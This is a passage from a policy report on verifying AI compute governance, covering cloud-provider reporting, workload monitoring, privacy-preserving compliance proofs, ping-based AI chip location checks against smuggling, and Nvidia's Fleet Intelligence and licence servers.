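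For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that each centre keep a register of what its chips did. Inspectors would verify the entries, partly by re-running some of the work, and check whether the unaccounted chip-hours are enough for a violation. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second and running at 40 percent of that rate, and inspectors can account for 95 percent of the chip-hours in a 30-day month. The other 360,000 chip-hours could supply about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Twenty such centres working together, or one centre over twenty months, could therefore reach the threshold.

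Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence so that inspectors needn't rely on the chips alone: the chips' own security features, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. External devices could work with chips already in use and don't require trust in the chip's maker. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip features and the external devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, though how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

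### What a cloud company can do

Cloud companies already collect much of the information that chip designers are trying to obtain. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give them four roles in regulation:

- **Securing.** The company protects its customers' models from theft with guards, firewalls and up-to-date firmware. Heim and colleagues think current measures would stop most opportunists but not hackers working for a government.
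- **Record keeping.** It stores information about customers and their use of chips, much of which it already needs for billing.
- **Verifying.** It checks who its customers are and whether their use matches what they declared.
- **Enforcing.** It slows or cuts off customers who break the rules. Closing an account is easy, but blocking one particular model isn't currently possible without looking at the customer's code or data.

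Reporting to the government is a separate duty from keeping records. Heim and colleagues suggest that a company could keep most records to itself and report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A US rule proposed in 2024 would instead have required a report on every large training run by a foreign customer.

The simplest way to estimate a customer's compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the hours rented and an assumed rate of use. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues say that 10^26 FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent use. At 10^15 FLOP a second, the speed Shavit assumes for an H100, the same calculation gives about 38,000 chips. Performance counters, power use and network traffic can improve the estimate, and some companies already collect this data to maintain their machines.

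The sources also differ in how easily a customer can falsify them. Names, addresses and payment details are fairly easy to fake. Billing records are very hard to alter because they come from the cloud company's own systems. A customer can change a job's pattern of power use or network traffic, but this usually makes the job less efficient.

### Split jobs and misread workloads

A customer can avoid a reporting threshold by dividing a job among several cloud companies. Banks call the equivalent trick structuring, where someone splits a large payment to keep each part below the reporting limit. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a customer could split a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run evenly among six companies, and none would have to report it. A customer could also train a model partly with one company and then move it to another.

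Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models takes about ten times as much compute as the last. With a threshold just above today's models, a customer would need more than ten providers to stay under it, and few providers have enough chips to be useful. This argument is weaker when the threshold is well below the frontier, or when better algorithms let a smaller training run produce an equally capable model. To detect splitting, someone has to add up each customer's compute use across providers. That requires reliable identity checks and some sharing of commercial information, which may raise antitrust problems.

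Cloud companies may also mistake one kind of work for another. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster. Most of the research in this area used jobs the researchers had run themselves, on a small range of hardware, so accuracy in a commercial data centre could be lower. Even 95 percent accuracy might not be enough. If 10 of a company's 1,000 large jobs were reportable and the classifier was wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction, it would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 jobs that were not reportable.

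Customers may also disguise their work, for instance by adding pointless calculations. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) has since tested five kinds of evasion. Kimpson measured the electric current flowing to a GPU and fitted a model to the readings from permitted work, which consisted of idling and answering queries with a trained AI model. The monitor flags any readings that don't fit. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

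The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 GPUs would send inspectors about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. The monitor also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor may later miss the same activity and show no sign of a fault. Kimpson's permitted work covered only two activities, so it is also unclear how the monitor would handle a legitimate new use. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

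### What to put in a report

A regulator could ask for anything from a chip's serial number to the finished model. More detailed reports support stronger conclusions but do more damage if they leak.

| Field | What a regulator could conclude | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Which chip the report concerns, and whether it is on a list of missing chips | How many chips the owner has, once there are enough reports |
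| Hours used | The most computation the chip could have done | How busy the business is |
| Total FLOP | Whether the owner could have trained a model above a threshold | The scale of the owner's research, and perhaps when its next model is due |
| Customer identity | Whom to question, and whether several accounts belong to one company | Business relationships, and personal details if the customer is an individual |
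| Workload type | Whether the chips were training a model, running one or doing something else | Changes in the company's plans |
| Code | How the company trained the model | Trade secrets |
| Training data | Whether the model learned from restricted material, such as biological sequences | Trade secrets and other people's private information |
| Weights | What the model can do, after testing | The model itself |

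Cloud companies generally have or can estimate the first four fields, and can often infer the fifth. They don't normally look at the last three, which are the customer's content rather than records of use. This distinction also matters in US constitutional law.

Reports are much more useful when they include both total FLOP and the customer's identity. The FLOP figure can give a reason to investigate, and the identity is needed to detect a job that has been split up. For a rule based on a compute threshold, those two fields may be enough for routine reports, with the workload type added when a customer comes close to the limit. A rule about training data or dangerous abilities requires some access to content.

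### Reducing the report to yes or no

Often a regulator only needs to know whether a company followed a rule. Confidential computing could let the company show this without handing over its records. The company and the regulator would first agree on a short program, for example one that adds up signed meter readings and checks whether the total is below 10^26 FLOP. The company would then run the program on its records inside a trusted execution environment. The regulator would use attestation to confirm that the agreed program ran, and would receive only a signed yes or no.

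A drawback is that the regulator has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has fully validated these methods in commercial use. O'Gara and colleagues list extending these methods to training across many machines as an open problem. One difficulty is that each chip may handle only part of the data or part of the model, so a report from a single chip can't verify the whole run.

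A zero-knowledge proof instead relies on mathematics to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company would publish a hash of its records, which would commit it to them, and express the calculation as a very long list of equations. It would then produce a proof that it holds records that match the hash and satisfy every equation. The regulator could check this proof without seeing the records.

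Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation. Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic proofs were too inefficient to use on the largest training runs. A proof about a few thousand meter readings should take much less computing than a proof about the training itself, but the regulator would then have to trust the meters, so the scheme would again depend on hardware.

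Neither method verifies that the company supplied the right records. It could run the agreed test on a harmless model and deploy a different one, unless something like Shavit's logged hashes ties the tested model to the chips that trained it. Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a secret figure. A regulator who may keep choosing new thresholds can halve the range of possible values with each question, so 20 questions would locate the figure to within about a millionth of the original range. The rules would have to fix the questions in advance. They would also need an appeals process, because a company that wrongly fails may have to reveal the underlying records to clear itself.

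### What exists so far

Cloud billing records and attestation of individual machines are both in commercial use. Cloud companies also sell confidential computing, but mostly to customers who rent the machines directly. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Google offers it on rented machines but not to customers who query its Gemini models through Vertex AI, its hosted AI service. The paper estimates that providers could adapt their existing systems if a regulator gave them two or three years.

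*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a small working prototype that produces signed training records. An engineer submits a model, data and settings to a platform, which does the training and issues a signed list of hashes that others can later use to check whether anyone has altered the files. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images. Because the platform does the training, the prototype doesn't face Shavit's problem of an owner who controls the chips and wants to deceive the inspector.

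Shavit's full system of snapshots, transcripts and inspections remains a proposal. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures, suitable network taps and mutually trusted clusters among the things still to be developed or built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for one of these, a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but leaves the problem of hidden chips to other work. Scher and Thiergart expected most verification methods to need years of research. They suggested that, in the meantime, inspectors could make up for much of the missing technology by counting chips in data centres and setting up security cameras there.

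## Measurements and cost studies: checking where a chip is

Inspectors can count only the chips in data centres they know about, so if a buyer in Malaysia sends his chips on to China, somebody first has to notice that they are gone. A ping-based location check is a cheap way to do that. Researchers have measured parts of it on real networks and chips, so the evidence is firmer than for chip licences, but nobody has published a full trial.

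### From milliseconds to kilometres

A ping-based check times a chip's signed reply to a challenge from a server at a known place, called a landmark. Suppose the buyer says the chip is in Singapore, and the landmark is there too. A reply after 1 millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply from Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, as an engineer from the chip-security company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That raises the minimum over the internet to about 26 milliseconds, and real cables add more time because they don't run in straight lines.

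The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign the challenge. Each millisecond of signing adds 150 kilometres to the circle's radius unless the regulator subtracts it, and subtracting too much would make the chip look closer than it is.

Much of the later work builds on *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A later implementation guide with the same title describes the procedure in more detail. Each landmark takes about 20 readings and keeps the fastest, since congestion can only add delay. That reading gives a circle around the landmark, and the chip should be where the circles from several landmarks overlap.

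To shrink the circles, the guide has the landmarks time messages to one another and draw a curve of how far a message could have come in a given time, with about 95 percent of the observed distances falling below it. The smaller circles are more useful, but they will sometimes leave out a chip that is where it is reported to be, whereas a circle based on the speed of light always contains the chip if the timing is right.

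### Why a slow reply proves little

A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from near or far. If the Singapore landmark gets its reply after 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres of it, a range that includes Singapore and Shenzhen. An internet provider may have sent the message through another country, or the owner may have delayed it on purpose.

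Delaying replies can hide a chip's location, but it can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a deliberately delayed reply produces a suspiciously large area of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. Such a large area is a reason to ask questions, though a bad network connection would produce the same result.

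To look closer than it is, a chip has to reply faster than the regulator expects. IAPS warns that a smuggler could do this with dark fibre, spare cable that avoids the usual congestion and detours. Suppose ordinary traffic from Shenzhen takes 50 milliseconds and the landmark's curve reflects this. A private line that took 27 milliseconds could then make the chip look about 1,400 kilometres away instead of 2,600. This would not work if the regulator required a reply within 1 millisecond, but over fibre the landmark would then have to be within 100 kilometres of the chip, so a stricter check needs more landmarks.

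IAPS estimates that GPS is accurate to roughly 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 kilometres for timing methods. But the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. A chip using GPS calculates its position from signals that its owner could replace, whereas in timing methods the landmark takes the measurement itself. The guide suggests adding antennas for authenticated satellite signals at sites near a restricted country, where a 100-kilometre error could show a chip on the wrong side of the border.

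### What it would cost

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

The size of the network probably explains much of the difference. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite the same IAPS study for costs of under $1 million for the firmware and another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The landmark cost is for 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At that price, $1 million would pay for eight landmarks for five years, which might be enough to cover a few smuggling routes but not the whole world.

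Five years of the larger landmark network would cost about $13 million to $64 million, or $13 to $64 per chip if it covered a million chips. That is far less than smuggled chips can sell for. AI Frontiers mentions a deal in which more than 8,000 chips went to Russia for $300 million, or about $37,000 each.

These totals leave out the people who would act on the results. CSET wants a single organisation to keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and to report any chip that is somewhere else. It also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, and physical inspections to follow up leads. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS would be short of resources even if it received the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027.

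### Pings and inspectors

CSET compared location checks on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It concluded that pings and physical inspections were the most feasible methods, and that pings were more cost-effective and would scale better as the number of chips grew. The last column of the table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings, which are similar to CSET's except that they rate return requests as highly as pings, while CSET considers pings more robust.

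| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | Landmarks time signed replies | Cannot reach a chip that is switched off or offline | High |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers with records | Expensive, and the owner can stage it | High |
| Return request | The owner sends a randomly chosen chip to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours | The office needs secure storage and staff who can spot a fake | High |
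| Video inspection | Inspectors watch a live feed from the data centre | AI can generate false footage | Medium |
| Document checks | Auditors trace a sample of chips through shipping papers | Forged papers | Low |

Pings and inspections work well together because each can catch what the other misses. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A dummy server would fail a ping because it can't sign the challenge with the missing chip's key. Chips that are switched off can't answer a ping, but an inspector can see them in a warehouse.

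The smuggler in the Malaysian case passed his inspection with real chips and then shipped them to China. With daily pings, the chips would have stopped replying, or replied more slowly, soon after they left. CSET proposes using pings to find such leads and sending inspectors to investigate them.

### Tests on real chips

Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the ping check on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, which suggests that a landmark network wouldn't need new buildings or machines. However, nobody seems to have published how accurate the demonstration's location estimates were.

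The accuracy figures that supporters quote come from studies of ordinary computers. The guide *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that used 80 landmarks from a network of about 3,500 machines. Its median error in Europe was under 100 kilometres, so up to half of the estimates could have been worse than that. A 2024 study by Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. According to the guide, accuracy depends on the regional network and needs testing. Europe and the United States have dense, well-connected networks, but much of the suspected smuggling runs through Southeast Asia. Nvidia's opt-in monitoring software also estimates location from network delay, and PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes its accuracy as similar to looking up an internet address.

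*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tested whether the right chip is answering, which matters as much as the timing of the answer. Someone who extracts a chip's private key could move the chip to China and leave a decoy in Singapore to sign the challenges. The landmark would then time the decoy's replies, which give no information about where the chip is.

The proposed remedy is to identify a chip by its physical quirks. Many processing units inside the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they reach it. Before selling the chip, the maker would record the results for many random starting numbers (seeds). Each later check would use a seed not used in earlier checks, so a decoy couldn't repeat an old answer.

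Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 chips, a newer model than the H100, and ran the test ten times on each with two seeds. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent. That is a good result for 24 chips, but at the bottom of the interval, each round of checks on 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 errors.

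Timing is the harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A variation of just 1 percent would create 29 milliseconds of uncertainty, more than the minimum round trip over fibre between Singapore and Shenzhen. An owner who could run the test slightly faster could use the time saved to hide the chip's move. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk and say the fingerprints also need testing after transport, restarts and changes in temperature. For now, the method looks more useful for confirming a chip's identity than for measuring its distance.

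### False alarms and automatic shutdowns

If a regulator checked 100,000 lawful chips every day and the system wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, the regulator would get 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. This rate is only an illustration, because nobody has published one for AI chips. If the system only sends reports, the false alarms create a lot of work. If it also controls a gate that acts automatically, 100 lawful chips stop every day. A company training a model on 10,000 chips would lose ten on an average day, and its chance of losing none on a given day would be about 1 in 22,000.

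Real smuggling would be hard to pick out among the daily alarms. If smugglers diverted 500 chips a year from the same population and the system detected every one, it would raise between one and two new real alarms a day, or about one in every 74 new alarms.

Repeating the check helps a lot, because a smuggled chip keeps failing while most network faults go away. The guide recommends comparing readings over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious pattern persists. If errors were independent, the chance of a lawful chip failing on three given days in a row would be one in a billion, and the regulator would see about one such false alarm in 27 years. But errors aren't independent. When an internet provider changes a data centre's route to the landmarks, every chip in the building may reply slowly for weeks. With a report, an official could see that all the chips changed at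 once and call the provider, whereas a gate without a human check would shut down the whole site.

Accurate location also matters more for a gate. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that determines its location and restricts itself in a prohibited area, and note that sites near a controlled border need unusually high accuracy. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from North Korea, so location estimates with an error of 100 kilometres couldn't alone show which side of the border a chip was on.

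Waiting for a person to review the evidence would do little harm. A week-long review would give a smuggled chip one more week of use in a working life of several years. Under the guide, chips could slow down or stop after failed checks only once thorough testing had confirmed the system's accuracy and security. IAPS mentions a milder response, in which a suspect chip keeps working but exchanges data with other chips more slowly until its owner explains. This would slow a large training run far more than work on a single chip.

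### Objections

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. The same GPU in Singapore might be serving an American firm's cloud customers, or it might be helping to train a model for a middleman linked to China. This is correct, and better timing would not help. The guide acknowledges that restricted users who rent chips in permitted countries are outside the system's scope. Catching them requires cloud companies to check their customers' identities.

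The same article says real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. That seems too pessimistic about the pings, which computers would send automatically, but it is a reasonable worry about the investigations.

Offline data centres are another gap, because an air-gapped chip can't reply to a landmark. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, defends a US bill of the same name that would require location checks. For offline sites, it points to periodic on-site audits, which the bill would allow. This works if such sites are few. If claiming to be offline is an easy way to avoid the pings, smugglers will make the claim too, and the location checks won't reduce the inspectors' work.

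Even at connected sites, a chip that stops reporting may have failed rather than been smuggled. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, 450 of the 100,000 chips would stop reporting each year because of faults, nearly as many as the 500 that smugglers took in the example above. Owners would therefore have to report chips that they scrap or sell.

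Chips in shipping crates and warehouses can't reply either, and this may be the most serious gap. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia and then re-exports them to China. Those chips may never have been switched on in Malaysia. If so, the landmarks would have no record of the move, because the chips had never contacted them. To treat the missing contact as a lead, the regulator would need a registry of every chip sold and a deadline for each chip's first reply.

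An attacker could also target the landmarks. If someone secretly moved a rented landmark from Singapore to Shenzhen, a chip in Shenzhen would appear to be in Singapore. Hacking the landmark to falsify its timings would have the same effect. The guide's defence is to combine readings so that the result stays accurate even if some landmarks are compromised. The landmarks also time one another, so a move of 2,600 kilometres should show up in those timings.

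Letting the chip do the timing creates a different weakness. The Rambus engineer describes a private data centre that impersonates Google's servers, so that the chip appears to be 5 milliseconds from one of them. He proposes that the servers prove their identity to the chip, just as the chip does to a landmark.

Some critics worry that tracking would give hackers a new way into the chips. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that a location check adds no real opening for attack, but a remote shutdown could. He is mostly right, although owners would have to let the landmarks' messages through their firewalls. That is a reason to keep the location report separate from the gate. CAIS Action Fund quotes the Chip Security Act as saying that it doesn't require a kill switch.

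### How much smuggling it would stop

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move now, so there is no reliable baseline. CNAS estimated that 100,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million, according to AI Frontiers. An Nvidia spokesperson calls smuggling a "nonfactor" and says recent court cases show diversion of less than half of one percent (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). But the research group Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supply around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*).

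These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because a small share of Nvidia's sales could make up a large share of China's supply. The Nvidia spokesperson also said that tens of millions of the company's GPUs were in use in approved countries. Half of one percent of 20 million is 100,000, the same as the CNAS estimate.

CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. Smugglers could keep chips offline or rent them abroad instead. CSET recommends that companies first try different methods, and BIS could then require the best ones. During such a trial, officials could secretly move some chips and see how many the system detected, and how many lawful chips it flagged by mistake. They still couldn't measure how many chip purchases the checks had deterred smugglers from making.

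## Systems in use: chip monitoring and licence servers

Nvidia already runs two systems that each do part of what a regulator would want. Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software for data centres, reports on AI chips but can't stop them. Nvidia's licence servers for virtual-GPU software slow down a GPU whose user has no licence, although the company built them to get paid for software, not to control AI.

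### What Fleet Intelligence collects

The customer installs a program called an agent on each server that contains GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, an administrator creates an enrolment token on Nvidia's website and enters it on the server, which appears in the customer's online inventory within about five minutes. In its notes on the agent's code, Nvidia (2026) says the agent records how busy each GPU is and its power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, along with similar readings for the rest of the server. Nvidia does not list the customer's code, training data or model weights among the data recorded.

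Once a day, or on request, the agent also obtains a signed attestation from the chip. Nvidia's attestation service checks it, much as it does for Intel's service, and returns a pass or a fail. This works for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest chip generations, but not for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. For Hopper chips, Nvidia has only the agent's reports. The agent is open-source software on a computer that the customer controls, so a dishonest customer could alter it to report chips that are no longer there. Intel's service can attest an H100, so the limitation seems to come from Fleet Intelligence rather than the chip.

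Location reporting is weaker still. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre, a state or a country, and lists a new machine as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in one. This suits a company tracking its own equipment, but a smuggler could label a server in Shenzhen "Singapore". The location estimate based on network delay that PC Guide described would be harder to fake, though it is rough.

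The customer sees graphs, alerts and a downloadable inventory. Nvidia's servers keep the records for 365 days by default, but the customer can change that period even though it is the one under inspection. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from all its users to predict failures. It doesn't say in the launch post or the user guide whether its staff can look up a named customer's records.

### Why Nvidia says it can't switch a chip off

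The agent only reads data. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it said the software could not change a GPU's configuration or operation, and that its GPUs had no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking technology.

Nvidia had set out its objections that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a built-in switch would give hackers a single point to attack and make foreign buyers trust US technology less. Its historical example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 National Security Agency project that encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them, and in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia also rejected a comparison with remotely erasing a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

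These objections are most convincing against a secret switch that somebody can trigger from outside. A chip licence needs no such switch, but the worry about a single point of failure also applies to its signing keys. Nvidia is also right about the phone, because a feature the owner controls can't restrain the owner. Fleet Intelligence can't enforce anything for the same reason.

"Cannot" also depends on the software Nvidia supplies now, since the company could issue firmware like Petrie's that checks for a licence.

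### From optional tool to requirement

Nvidia first presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional way to keep data centres running efficiently. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Nvidia made it generally available, free of charge, in May 2026.

By November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia also had to enrol in the software to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that they will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits. Nvidia will also carry out physical inspections after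 delivery. The announcement came the day before Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, faced questions from Congress about smuggling.

Nvidia has not described any penalty for a neocloud that fails to comply with the requirement, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company has also not given a start date or said how it will check location.

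Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that nobody can calculate the share covered without knowing how many chips the requirement applies to. The share is probably small, since Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service alone and its spokesperson put the number in approved countries at tens of millions. A breakdown by country and chip generation would also help, since monitoring a Hopper chip in Texas does nothing to stop smuggling through Malaysia.

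### A gate that Nvidia already runs

Virtual-GPU software lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers on one physical server, share a GPU. Companies use the licensed products mostly for remote desktops and graphics work. Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide* explains how the licences work:

1. The virtual machine starts, with its GPU at full capability.
2. It contacts a licence server, using a configuration file that an administrator has put on the machine.
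3. The server lends it a licence from the pool that the customer has obtained from Nvidia.
4. The machine returns the licence when it shuts down or, if the administrator prefers, when the user logs out.

A machine that fails to get a licence keeps running, but its GPU performance drops in stages, 20 minutes and 24 hours after startup.

If a machine loses power without shutting down properly, its licence stays on loan for seven days, according to Nvidia (2025). A machine that loses contact with the server can presumably also keep using its licence until the loan runs out. Administrators can shorten the loan by changing a setting on the virtual machine, so the user has some control over its length. A regulator issuing chip licences would have to keep that control for itself.

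To manage the pool, the server records which machine has each licence. It identifies the machine by its MAC address, a number assigned to its network adapter. That is enough for counting licences, but an administrator can change a virtual machine's address, so this method would be too unreliable for a chip licence. The record also doesn't show what anyone computed. Nvidia hosts some licence servers, and customers can run others in their own data centres, so the record may never leave the customer's site.

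This gate has been in ordinary use for years, and some of its failures affect honest customers. The known issues that Nvidia listed in November 2026 include licensing that fails after a driver upgrade, machines that can't get a licence through a proxy server, and a control panel that wrongly shows a system as unlicensed. A company that repeatedly creates and kills test machines can also run out of licences it has paid for, because the killed machines still hold them. Nvidia doesn't publish how often these problems occur, so the rate of false lockouts is unknown here too. The consequences are mild, since the user gets a 20-minute grace period before the GPU slows down.

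The same leniency makes the gate easy to cheat. The 20 minutes run from the moment the machine starts, so restarting it would apparently give the user another 20. For some products, Nvidia's software makes no check at all and the company relies on the contract. An earlier version of the guide said that on servers for heavy computation, Nvidia enforced only one licence per virtual machine. A machine with eight GPUs would have needed eight licences, seven of them required only by contract. Relying on contracts is workable for a software company because most of its customers don't want to be sued, but the threat of a lawsuit is less likely to deter a smuggler, who has already accepted much worse risks.

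This is consistent with Nvidia's statement about kill switches, because the check is in software that the customer chose to use, and anyone who doesn't want it can still use the GPU for other work. But the check shows that Nvidia is willing to let a remote server affect a GPU's performance when the customer has agreed to it.

| | Fleet Intelligence | Virtual-GPU licence server |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the GPU | None | Slows it if the machine has no licence |
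| Record | The chip's condition and use | Which machine has which licence |
| Who holds the record | Nvidia, on the customer's behalf | Nvidia or the customer, depending on who runs the server |
| Lost connection | The chip keeps working and the reports stop | The machine probably keeps working until the loan ends |
| Place among the four cases | Report only | Both if Nvidia runs the server, closer to gate only if the customer does, and neither where Nvidia relies on the contract |

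### When a chip stops reporting

The easiest way for a smuggler to avoid Fleet Intelligence is not to install it. The new requirement applies to neoclouds, and a shell company doesn't have to call itself one. Nvidia may not have a contract with the buyer, because it sells chips to computer makers, whose servers then go to data centres and cloud companies. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

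The software is more useful against a company that enrols its chips and diverts them later. The missing chips would disappear from its inventory or appear in someone else's. During an audit, BIS could ask the company for a fresh attestation from every chip in its purchase records, which would expose any dummy servers. The software still wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting the chips remotely, which the Commerce Department addressed separately in a November 2026 rule on remote access.

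A smuggler could, however, keep a diverted chip reporting by leaving the agent running in Shenzhen and routing its messages through a computer in Singapore. The attestation would still pass, and Nvidia would need a ping-based location check to detect the rerouting.

A silent chip is stronger evidence of smuggling when honest customers' chips rarely go silent. In an example with invented numbers, five of 1,000 customers divert their chips and stop reporting. If reporting is voluntary, perhaps a fifth of the others also stop at some point, because they dislike sharing data or can't be bothered to fix a broken agent. That makes 199 honest customers and five smugglers, so about one silent customer in 41 is a smuggler. If reporting is compulsory and customers must explain any gap, perhaps only one honest customer in 200 stays silent. That makes about five honest customers, so half of the silent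 customers are smugglers. The November requirement could therefore make silence worth investigating even if the software stays the same.

The pattern of missing reports also matters. If the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case had been enrolled, in servers of eight, 300 servers would have stopped reporting at about the same time and not resumed, which ordinary faults seldom cause. An official could notice that without sophisticated statistics, but would miss chips that nobody had enrolled unless he also had a registry of sales.

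Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, on a no-sale list in June 2025 after somebody blocked inspections of some shipments, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang said in December 2026 that Nvidia still had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, and the Justice Department was investigating. Refusing further sales is also the obvious penalty for a neocloud that won't install Fleet Intelligence. That would block future shipments, but the chips already delivered would keep working.

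### Checking Nvidia's claims

Anyone can check Nvidia's claim that the agent only collects data by reading its code, but Nvidia cites no independent audit in either of its posts about Fleet Intelligence. Its claim that its GPUs contain no kill switch is much harder to test, because the relevant firmware and circuits are mostly private. Researchers might find a switch, but if they didn't, they could not be sure that there was none.

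Nvidia's statements about smuggling have held up worst. In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, five months after his general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed. He later testified that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he learned of the ban only some time after it began. By December 2026 he was telling senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. The 2025 statement may have accurately described what Nvidia had found, but its value as evidence depends on how thoroughly Nvidia searched, and a company that sells the chips has little commercial reason to look hard.

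Counting chips has the same weakness. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren attacks Huang's claim to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, citing reports that some have since appeared in Shanghai. Even if those reports are right, the count could have been correct on the day it was made, as it was for the inspectors in Malaysia.

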